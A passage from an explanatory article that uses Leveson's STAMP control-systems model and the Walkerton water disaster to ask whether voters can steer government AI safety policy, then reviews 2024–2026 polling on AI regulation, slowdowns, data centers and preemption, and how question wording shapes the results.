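# Voters and Public Opinion as a Control on Government AI Safety Policy

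## What does it mean to call voters a controller of government?

Democratic governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) eventually answer to voters. Their AI safety policy consists of the laws, orders and standards with which they try to stop AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Voters choose legislators and, in many countries, the head of the executive. Between elections, they answer pollsters, write to their representatives and give money to campaign groups. Political scientists have long studied how much these actions influence policy. Safety engineering offers another way to frame the question, developed for aircraft, chemical plants and drinking water. It splits the question of whether voters matter into narrower ones that evidence can help answer.

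### Safety as a control problem

In *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) set out a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods look for a broken part or a chain of breakages. Leveson thinks these methods miss many modern accidents, in which every part works as designed. A handbook for engineers by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, in which no component failed. Its leg sensors produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, the software treated the signal as a landing, and the engines shut down 40 meters above the planet.

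On this view, safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test a valve on a bench to learn whether it is reliable, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. A system is kept safe by safety constraints, which are limits on behavior that must hold to avoid harm. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and toxic gas must stay in its tank. A controller is a person or body that tries to keep something below it within such limits. It sends control actions down and receives feedback, which is information about what is happening below. Leveson uses the term "safety control structure" for all the levels of controllers together. In a plant, an operator controls the machinery, a manager controls the operator, and a regulator controls the company, each setting limits for the level below.

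She takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions that any controller needs. A thermostat satisfies all of them in miniature, and each has a counterpart for voters:

- A goal. The thermostat has its set temperature. Voters would need some limit that they want government to enforce on AI companies.
- A means of action. The thermostat can switch on the heating. Voters can remove a government, or make it fear removal.
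- The ability to observe. The thermostat has a sensor. Voters have the news, official reports and their own dealings with AI.
- A model of the process. The thermostat needs only a temperature reading and a rule or two about heating. Voters need at least a rough picture of what AI systems can do, what the companies are doing about it, and what a given law would change.

The last two depend on each other, since a controller's picture of the process (its process model) becomes outdated without good feedback. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators received a signal that a valve had moved when it had not, because the wiring registered only that power had reached the valve. A voter who reads that the president has signed an AI safety bill is in much the same position. The voter knows that the bill has become law, but not whether any company has changed its conduct, which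 is usually harder to find out.

Controllers can also fail in the actions they take or omit. Leveson sorts these failures into four kinds, each of which could occur in AI policy. The first is an unsafe action, such as a legislature making companies publish working details of a dangerous capability in the name of openness. The second is a missing action, as when voters who want limits on AI pick their candidate for his tax plan and tell him nothing about AI. The third is an action at the wrong time, such as a legislature requiring safety tests a year after companies have released the models in question. The fourth is an action that stops too soon or continues too long. Public anger after an accident may lead to a new inspectorate but fade before anyone has funded it. A statute may also keep a technical threshold long after developers have learned to build dangerous models that fall below it.

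### Where the engineers put the public

Leveson's general diagram of safety control in a regulated American industry has two columns, one for developing a product and one for operating it. "Congress and Legislatures" is at the top of each. Legislation passes down to regulatory agencies, courts, insurers, unions, and associations of firms and of users, which share the next level. The levels below are company management, then project or operations managers, and finally the people and machines that do the work. Information reaches the legislature through government reports, lobbying, hearings and open meetings, and accidents.

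In the scheme, nobody is above Congress. The public appears only in the user associations, the open meetings, and a remark that people tend to turn to the courts where no regulator exists and they have no other way to make managers care about safety. Her account of American drug safety includes patients but mostly gives them duties. They should follow their doctor's instructions and take their medicine as prescribed.

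Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer whose work Leveson builds on, came closer to including voters in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). In his text, society is the highest controller and "seeks to control safety through the legal system", while also wanting jobs and a healthy trade balance. In his diagram, though, the top box is government. "Public Opinion" is a label beside it, and changing public awareness is one of several outside stresses on the system, along with market pressure and the pace of technology.

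Analysts can reasonably leave voters out, because they have to draw a boundary somewhere and Leveson allows them to treat whatever lies beyond it as part of the environment. An engineer making an aircraft safer can take Congress as given. That is harder with AI, because much of the law is still unwritten and what legislatures will decide is one of the main unknowns. Moving the boundary up one level to include voters gives the following structure.

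| Controller | Acts on | Control actions (down) | Feedback (up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Legislature and elected executive | Votes, answers to polls, letters and calls | News, official reports, televised hearings, own experience of AI |
| Legislature | Executive | Statutes, budgets, oversight | Agency reports, testimony, audits |
| Executive | Regulator | Orders, appointments, enforcement priorities | Regulator's reports, expert advice |
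| Regulator | AI company | Rules, inspections, penalties | Incident reports, test results, whistleblowers |
| AI company | AI system | Training, access limits, shutdown | Evaluations, monitoring, user complaints |

The table simplifies how real countries work. Americans elect both a president and a Congress, so the link from voters splits in two. Where no agency is in charge of AI, the fourth row exerts little control and the courts exert more. Civil society (campaign groups, unions, professional bodies, the press, independent researchers) is outside the column but affects several links at once. For example, a newspaper adds to the feedback when it exposes a hidden test result, and a campaign strengthens a control action when it gets many people to write to a senator. AI companies also influence levels beyond the one directly above them when they lobby legislators or spend money on elections.

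In the table, votes, polls and constituents' letters make up the electoral signal, which runs downward from voters to government as a control action. This differs from ordinary speech, in which people often call an election result or a poll "feedback" for politicians. Feedback is information a controller receives about the thing it controls, whereas a control action is an attempt to change that thing. A vote replaces officials or keeps them, and a poll warns them of what the next vote may do. A news story about a chatbot that helped someone plan an attack is feedback, because it changes what voters believe about AI and can affect policy only through what they do next.

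The line is not perfectly clean. A mother who writes to her congressman about what a chatbot told her son is pressing him to act and also informing him about AI systems, so a single letter can carry both. Leveson's diagram has lobbying on its way up, and for an AI company that seems right, since the company is one of the things under control. For constituents it would be wrong once they have a box of their own above the legislature. (Political scientists have a thermostat model too, which describes how opinion and policy respond to each other.)

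### Delay

Every control loop has lags, and Leveson distinguishes three. Dead time is the delay before the equipment responds to a command, which in politics runs from an election to a new law. The time constant is how long the process itself takes to respond, here from the law to a change in what companies do. Feedback delay arises because sensors take readings only at intervals, and in politics it runs from a change in AI systems to when ordinary people hear of it. Voters are further limited because they can give their strongest command only on election days. Rasmussen observed in the 1990s that technology was changing faster than management, and that legislation and regulation lagged further behind.

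Engineers have two common remedies for delay. They hand decisions to a lower level that gets its information sooner, or they act on a forecast of trouble before any measurement confirms it, which they call feedforward control. A legislature uses the first when it gives an agency power to write rules. Voters use the second when they demand protection from a danger that has not yet struck. But delegation puts the decision further from the voters, and a forecast gives them less evidence than an accident would.

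### Walkerton, Ontario

Leveson analyzes a disaster in which elected politicians played a large part. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from farm manure into a well that supplied Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002) that for more than 20 years the utility's staff had skipped the chlorine check on most days and entered made-up figures in the log. They believed the untreated water was safe.

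The provincial government had come to office in 1995 with a program of spending cuts and less regulation. In February 1996 its cabinet approved deep cuts to the environment ministry, despite officials' warnings about the danger to health and without assessing the risks. By 1998–99 the ministry had lost more than $200 million from its budget and over 750 staff, a reduction of more than 30 percent. The province also stopped testing water for its towns and left the job to private laboratories, which had no legal duty to tell anyone but their client about a bad result. In 1997 the health minister asked the environment minister to change the law or give assurances, but the environment minister declined to propose legislation.

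Some of the cuts made it harder for the public to monitor or influence the system. Leveson recounts that the government disbanded a committee through which citizens could comment on environmental standards and, by 1997, had shut down its province-wide program for monitoring drinking water. It also passed an act barring people from suing it for harm caused by the minister's failure to apply environmental rules, so they could not turn to the courts instead. CIELAP, a Canadian environmental policy institute, found that amendments to nearly every major environmental statute between 1995 and 1997 typically gave ministers more discretion and the public fewer opportunities to participate.

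Ontarians had some warning. The province's auditor and its environmental commissioner criticized the handling of groundwater in their annual reports, and in June 1998 Walkerton's council wrote to the premier asking him to resume testing. He did not reply. But residents had no test results from their own taps. In the first four months of 2000, a laboratory told the ministry five times that it had found signs of surface water in the town's supply. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances, and did not tell the local medical officer. On May 17 a new laboratory found *E. coli* and told only the utility, whose manager then assured health officials that the water was fine. Health officials warned the town to boil its water on May 21. Ontario had held an election in June 1999, between the cuts and the outbreak, and re-elected the same party. A Walkerton voter could have known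 on election day that the ministry was smaller, but had little way of knowing what this meant for the water.

More information alone would not have been enough. Residents disliked the taste of chlorine and pressed the utility to use less, an unsafe control action based on a wrong process model. The commissioners the town elected to supervise the utility received a critical inspection report in 1998, asked the manager about it, and took his word that he would fix the problems.

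The government of 1995 was not solely to blame either. The ministry's budget had already shrunk between 1992 and 1995. O'Connor concluded that prompt notice from the laboratory would have prevented at least 300 to 400 illnesses but probably none of the deaths. Continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak, but he says only that the cuts made the ministry less likely to notice that they were needed. The gap in reporting also existed before the laboratories closed. Probe International's *No more Walkertons* (2002) cites an earlier survey in which only 13 of the 21 medical officers who responded were receiving test results at all.

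After the deaths, the province required laboratories to report bad results directly to the ministry and the medical officer, which was the right action but came four years late. The inquiry later recommended a much wider overhaul. According to Leveson, the province had still not carried out most of it by 2003.

### Can an electorate be a controller at all?

An electorate differs from a thermostat in several ways that can make the comparison seem strained. A thermostat has one set temperature, while an electorate has millions of members who disagree, and most of them want several things at once, such as safe AI, jobs, cheap services and perhaps a lead over rival countries. A controller in a designed system has a list of duties, but nobody has assigned voters responsibility for AI safety. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so an individual voter has little reason to read about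 model evaluations. Voters are also the people the structure exists to protect, which seems to put them at the bottom of it as well as the top.

STAMP requires less of a controller than this objection assumes. A controller needs a goal, a means of action, a way to observe and a model of the process, but it doesn't have to be a single mind. Leveson puts Congress at the top of her diagram, even though it has 535 voting members who often disagree. She also says that safety control structures in social systems often evolve without a designer. Following Rasmussen, she allows for loose control, where the upper level sets an objective and lets the lower one choose the means. "Keep this safe or lose your seat" is a command of that kind. A controller can also be at risk from the process it controls, as airline pilots are.

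This seems right, but it limits the idea of voters as guardians. If the four conditions are the test, voters are a controller only where the conditions hold, and they may hold for drinking water but not for AI. The objections can be restated as doubts about particular conditions. Voters' disagreements and mixed motives cast doubt on whether they meet the goal condition, and their lack of any reason to study the subject casts doubt on whether they meet the model condition. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, since a controller that meets all four can still choose badly.

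Governments and AI companies supply much of what voters know about AI, and both have an interest in what voters conclude from it. This difficulty has no good parallel in engineering, where a controlled process such as a furnace does not try to persuade its controller. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that a control system performs no better than its measuring channel, and here the parties being controlled have partial control of that channel. This does not rule voters out as a controller, but it makes independent sources of information more important than the table alone would suggest.

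For AI policy, then, the four conditions turn into questions of fact:

- Do voters want a definite limit on what governments let AI companies do, and do enough of them hold to it when it conflicts with other things they want?
- Does AI affect how they vote, and do legislatures and executives change course when opinion moves?
- Can voters find out what governments, companies and AI systems are doing while there is still time to act?
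- Is their picture of AI, and of what a law would do to it, accurate enough that getting what they ask for would make anyone safer?

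## What do people say they want governments to do about AI?

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast and that government should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Polls in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found such majorities, regardless of who funded the polls. These results are less informative than they look, because "regulate AI" can mean anything from labeling political ads to banning the training of larger models.

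Two surveys make a good starting point because neither comes from a group that campaigns on AI and both used random samples instead of volunteers. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% said AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

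The other is a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together from May 15 to 18, 2026 (margin of error 3 points). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation.

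Headlines about polls on AI policy tend to lump together four different demands: some regulation; testing or licensing of frontier models; a slowdown or pause in AI development; and limits on data centers. A person can support any one of these without supporting the others.

### Some regulation

The wish for more regulation is the vaguest and probably the most widely shared. In a YouGov survey from September 2024, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a year earlier, and AI came first among the 40 industries YouGov asked about. The survey is included in the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI rules. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that polls often on AI, reports that 81% of voters in toss-up U.S. House districts backed guardrails and 8%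 preferred no regulation.

People also tend to support particular bills when pollsters ask about them. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers five proposals that Congress was considering. Majorities in both parties favored them, although respondents found the argument that regulation may harm innovation somewhat convincing. They also favored a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

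A very modest rule would satisfy someone who wants "some regulation". In an August 2024 YouGov poll for Tech Policy Press, 87% of voters wanted political ads to disclose their use of generative AI. A voter who wants only that rule still counts as a supporter of AI regulation, even though the rule would not make frontier models safer.

Voters don't see AI regulation as the federal government's job alone. In the May poll that Balara describes, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for it, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters in a January 2026 poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. But voters also don't want federal rules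 to override state laws on the same subject, which is known as preemption. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank on family policy, polled voters on preemption in June, September and November 2025, with samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000, and found overwhelming opposition in both parties each time.

### Testing and licensing

Support stays high when the proposal becomes more demanding. In January 2025, AIPI polled Americans for Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy. According to Public Citizen's summary, 73% supported requiring safety measures and security standards for advanced models, as well as approval from a government board before release. The board would have to certify that the company had properly accounted for extreme risks, which is effectively a licensing system. Democrats and Republicans supported the proposal at identical levels. Because it combines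 several requirements, we can't tell from this result how many people would have backed the approval board alone.

The AI Policy Institute polled voters again on June 10 and 11, 2026, surveying 1,007 likely voters. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans would choose binding safety rules over deregulation. It also found that 86% of voters wanted the most powerful systems to have an off switch that always works. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds also strongly favored a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test.

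Of the proposals in these polls, the off switch comes closest to what Leveson calls a safety constraint, because an inspector could at least ask a company to demonstrate the switch. In an AP-NORC poll, 8 in 10 adults said they wanted "human control", but almost nobody would reject that goal, and a general, a union official and an AI executive could each claim to be meeting it.

These numbers should be discounted somewhat because AIPI wants the policies it asks about, though it is hard to say by how much. The Fox figures on urgency and the public interest suggest that AIPI is right about the direction of public opinion, but they don't confirm its figure of 73% support for a licensing board.

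### A slowdown or pause

People who say AI is developing too fast may want the government to slow it down, but they may also want schools and employers to catch up, or may simply be uneasy. The view is widespread, though the share who hold it varies with the pollster and the question. In the January 2026 Fox News poll, 6 in 10 registered voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September 2026 poll said AI was moving too fast. Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress in New York, launched the organization behind that poll. Respondents in both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI.

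By September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain. These calls are unlikely to fully explain the public mood that AP-NORC measured two weeks later, because a majority already thought in January that AI was moving too fast. The two survey questions differ too much to show whether that majority has grown.

Young adults may have become more concerned about AI, however. In a January Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC survey, adults under 30 expressed more concern than those aged 60 and over. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' views of AI had become more negative after improving for two years, and that the change was sharpest among young adults.

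Majorities also favor caution when questions come closer to proposing an actual slowdown. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 survey, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Companies could in theory do this without any law. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of China. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

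Transformer ran its own poll with the firm PF Global in late 2026 and published it under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". It appeared in the same series on the 2028 election as Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026). A president could back a slowdown by urging companies to agree on one, by negotiating with China, or by signing a law that halts large training runs, and voters who support the first may oppose the last. The answer "too fast" is therefore good evidence that voters want caution, but much weaker evidence that they want a pause enforced by law.

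### Limits on data centers

Data centers are the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Stokel-Walker reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll released on Election Day 2026, 42% of registered voters said limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue to them. The poll measured how much people care about limits, so it probably understates how many would vote for one. Voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on such limits that same day. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, by the Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026), counts all but one as wins for limits.

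Other voters want better terms for data centers. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), a poll of 1,800 registered voters conducted December 16 to 18 for a manufacturing lobby, found that 73% thought data center projects should maximize job growth by using American-made materials. People who gave that answer may support building data centers.

Of the things people want governments to do about AI, blocking local data centers has the loosest connection to AI safety. A county that refuses a data center protects its own land, water and electricity supply, but the company may build it in another state. Only a limit on data centers that covered a whole country or most of the world's supply would do much to slow frontier AI, and even that would not require anyone to test a model. Politicians will misjudge many voters if they treat local votes against data centers and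 support for AI safety rules as the same demand.

### How far the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats lean the same way on most of these questions. The table also includes an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from the results sheet *Trump and AI* (2026), conducted on September 15 and 16, 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points.

| Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Reported in |
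|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | – | 54% | Labow |
| Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 83% | 82% | 77% | Balara |
| Put safety before innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI | about 60% | 50% | about 40% | Balara |

The gap between the parties is small when the question weighs the public's interests against innovation in general terms. It widens to 22 points on speed, where the majority among Republicans is small. The parties take opposite sides on working with other countries, which matters because a slowdown in one country alone would raise the objection about China. The 2024 YouGov survey found a similar pattern: 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Donald Trump's wanted more regulation of the industry.

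People largely agree that AI safety should come first, but they disagree about who is putting it first. Among Republicans in *Trump and AI*, 73% put safety first, but 42% thought Trump put innovation first and only 28% thought he put safety first. So at least 15% of Republicans wanted safety first and thought Trump put innovation first. Only 18% of Republicans disapproved of his handling of AI policy, while 42% weren't sure. Democrats have little advantage on the issue. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% of adults named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

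### How people rank their goals

Majorities want several things from AI policy, including safety. AP-NORC asked how important each of six goals should be to the government, in a poll reported by Fortune. Human control and protecting American workers ranked highest, with about 8 in 10 adults calling each extremely or very important. Most said the same of minimizing environmental harm and growing the economy, about half of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

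Republicans and Democrats agree about human control, workers and innovation. Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats give more weight to the environment. Respondents could call all six goals very important, so the ranking shows how widely people share each goal, but not which one they would give up.

Jobs are as prominent as human control in these answers, and much of what people want on jobs has nothing to do with slowing AI. *80% of Americans want AI workforce programs now* (Kornbluh and Rodney, Fortune, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a Milken-Harris poll. It also reports that 69% of the workers polled believed AI could create more opportunity than it eliminates, and that these workers did not want to stop the technology. A government could respond to them by funding retraining, without regulating frontier models.

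Although competition with China ranks low, 69% of respondents in the toss-up House districts that the AI Policy Institute surveyed put a priority on keeping AI out of the hands of enemies. Voters seem to worry more about what a hostile power might do with AI than about which country is ahead. A government could therefore win support for export controls by arguing that they keep AI from enemies, but the same argument would not persuade voters that AI should be developed faster.

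### A seven-country experiment

Most of these surveys did not require respondents to make trade-offs. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), political scientists at two Swedish universities, did require them. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata put their questions to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 respondents per country and quotas for age, gender and education.

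The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented packages whose features vary at random. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described benefits and risks at similar length. The proposals varied along three dimensions:

- Objective: strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation in AI.
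- Mode: government authorities develop the rules, or technology firms do.
- Level: the rules apply nationally, or internationally.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the features varied at random, the difference in how often people chose proposals with and without a feature measures its effect.

Giving a proposal a safety objective instead of an innovation objective raised the chance that people chose it from roughly 44% to 56%. Government authorship and international scope each made a difference about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because the objective could not affect the choice in the roughly 43% of pairs where both proposals had the same one. When the objectives differed, these figures imply that people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

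That is a clear majority, though well short of the 80% in the Fox poll. The two figures come from different countries and different questions, and respondents in the experiment had two other features to weigh. Inattention may also have made preferences look weaker, since about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
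|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Weak, not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
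| India | 4.77 | Weak | No clear preference | International |

The preference for safety held in all three areas of use. Respondents wanted government to make the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace. The wish for international rules was strongest for warfare. Left-right ideology made little difference to these preferences, but people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, favored safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that opinion may shift as people gain experience of AI, much as opinion on nuclear power has responded to accidents.

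They also estimated support for all eight combinations of the three features. The most popular was safety, government authority and international scope, which they compare to the European Union's AI Act. The least popular was innovation, private authority and national scope, which they compare to the current American approach. They say that approach is out of step with American respondents' preferences too. This is evidence of poor congruence (the match between policy and majority preference), but it is rather coarse because no real legal system reduces to three either-or choices. "Safety" in the experiment also included protection from harms at work, in policing and in war, so someone who chose it may never have thought about a frontier model escaping its developer's control.

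Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of the three. They had not planned this comparison in advance. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. Legislators and senior officials mostly belong to the elite group by education and income. If they share its views, they are more in favor of government writing the rules than most of the public, but less inclined to put safety first.

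## How firm are those opinions?

A person who tells a pollster that AI needs strict rules gives up nothing by saying so, and may never have thought about the subject before. If many answers are like that, a government that acts on them could lose majority support as soon as opponents describe the drawbacks of such rules.

### Answers made up on the spot

Philip Converse, an American political scientist, studied surveys that interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, so many people switched sides between interviews that their answers looked random. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he concluded that many of them had no real opinion and chose an answer anyway. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

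Many opinions on preemption are probably not firm. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, and 30% weren't sure. Only 11% of the same people were unsure whether AI should be more regulated. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which a trade association of technology companies paid for, Morning Consult put a similar choice to 1,978 registered voters without offering "don't know", and all of them picked a side.

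John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold a mixture of considerations that point in different directions, and answer from whichever come to mind first. Their answers are sincere, but a different question or news story that morning might have produced different ones. For example, *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), from the free-speech group FIRE, reports that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI and that 72% were concerned about government regulation. At least 44% must have had both concerns, so a pollster who mentions only one will get a lopsided answer.

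Some people also tend to agree with any statement put to them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with three statements about keeping advanced AI under control, and 82% to 86% did. When it asked about federal oversight in eight other ways, mostly by making people choose between two policies, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The questions covered somewhat different things, so the habit of agreeing can't explain the whole gap. But that habit is still a good reason to discount the claim at the top of Public Citizen's memo that 97% of Americans agree AI safety should be subject to rules.

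### The same policy in different words

Preemption is the best case for comparison, because groups on both sides have paid for polls about it.

| Who asked | When | What they asked | National rules, or blocking states | State power | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Nov. 2025 | One national policy, or 50 states each mandating their own | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies | Nov. 2025 | Should Congress use a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI? | 19% | 57% | 24% |
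| Tech Oversight Project | Dec. 2025 | Should states be able to make AI laws? | 24% | 57% | – |
| Annenberg | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | Who should take the lead on AI rules? | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| YouGov | Mar.–Apr. 2026 | Should the federal government block states from passing AI laws? | 31% | 40% | 30% |

Morning Consult ran both the TechNet poll and the poll behind the Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), less than a month apart. TechNet announced that voters want a single national policy, while the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, announced that they want states to make their own rules.

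People may want Washington to take the lead, as 52% did when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked, and still not want it to stop states from acting in the meantime. When the AI Policy Institute polled voters in June, half said states should be free to regulate AI as long as there is no federal law. Another 20% would leave the matter to the states with no time limit, and 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all.

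Differences in wording probably explain the rest of the spread. TechNet described the alternative to a national policy as "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", which sounds like a nuisance. The Institute for Family Studies mentioned a military spending bill, so some of its respondents may have been objecting to the procedure. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports 70% opposition to a ban on state laws, but the group told respondents in the question that a ban could roll back protections for children.

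Sponsors also choose how to describe the results. TechNet's summary says voters agree that state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the statement they agreed with was about "national security standards". The highlights of the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* claim majorities across parties. Among Trump voters, however, the findings show only a plurality opposed, at 43%, with 25% in support and 32% unsure, a weaker result than the 3-to-1 in the title suggests. The institute also counts its September poll as evidence on preemption, but that poll asked whether Congress should put child safety or help for the AI industry first.

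Support for bans depends even more on the alternative. In AI Policy Institute polling, respondents preferred a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning a local data center was 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. Navigator Research found a similar pattern when it tested two replies to an argument for building more data centers. A reply in favor of protecting consumers and making companies pay their share finished 44 points ahead, while one in favor of slowing or stopping construction finished 4 points ahead. Many people who choose a ban seem to be choosing the strictest option offered.

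The view that AI is moving too fast is firmer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February 2026, with 16% not sure and 19% content with the pace. AP-NORC's September poll, which gave respondents almost no room to express uncertainty, found 64% saying "too fast" and 27% "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The polls are seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but people without a firm view seem to lean toward "about right" when they have to choose.

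### Naming a cost

The usual argument against strict AI rules is that China would take the lead. Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters about this tradeoff from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it described the downside as American companies becoming less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so those who chose safety were giving up something they valued.

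A different wording produced a smaller lead. In March, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while about a quarter chose neither. An older study by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, also found that mentioning China softened support for restrictions, although 66% still preferred policies that limit rapid development.

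Falling behind China is a remote concern for most people, and none of these questions test whether they would accept lower wages, higher taxes or the loss of a useful product for the sake of safety. Voters who accept a vague national setback might still oppose safety rules that raise their own bills.

### What people know

People know less about AI than these large majorities might suggest. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults how much they had read or heard about recent developments in AI, and 31% answered a little or nothing at all. Among independents, 46% gave one of those answers. These are people's own estimates, so actual knowledge is probably lower.

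YouGov's spring survey asked people to compare AI with professionals at various tasks. On creating software, 34% thought AI was better, 24% thought it was worse and 23% weren't sure, while 37% expected it to be better a decade from now. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was better today and 28% expected it to be better in a decade. So the public expects AI in 2036 to be roughly as capable as it is now, yet in May, 71% told the same pollster that AI was advancing too fast. They may mostly mean that it is entering workplaces and schools too quickly. Voters who expect little further progress have little reason to ask for rules about more powerful models.

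Knowledge of AI law looks patchy too. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Those who had heard of it were mainly people who had looked for information about AI. Support for legal requirements depended more on political leaning and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. In the United States, a third of the likely voters in *Trump and AI* could not say whether the president put innovation or safety first, the same week he publicly attacked people who warn of AI disaster.

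### Arguments and party cues

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Program for Public Consultation, also tested what happens when people hear both sides. Respondents read a briefing, then five arguments for and five against requiring certain AI programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. The proposal covered programs that make decisions about matters such as loans, hiring and medical coverage, not frontier models as such.

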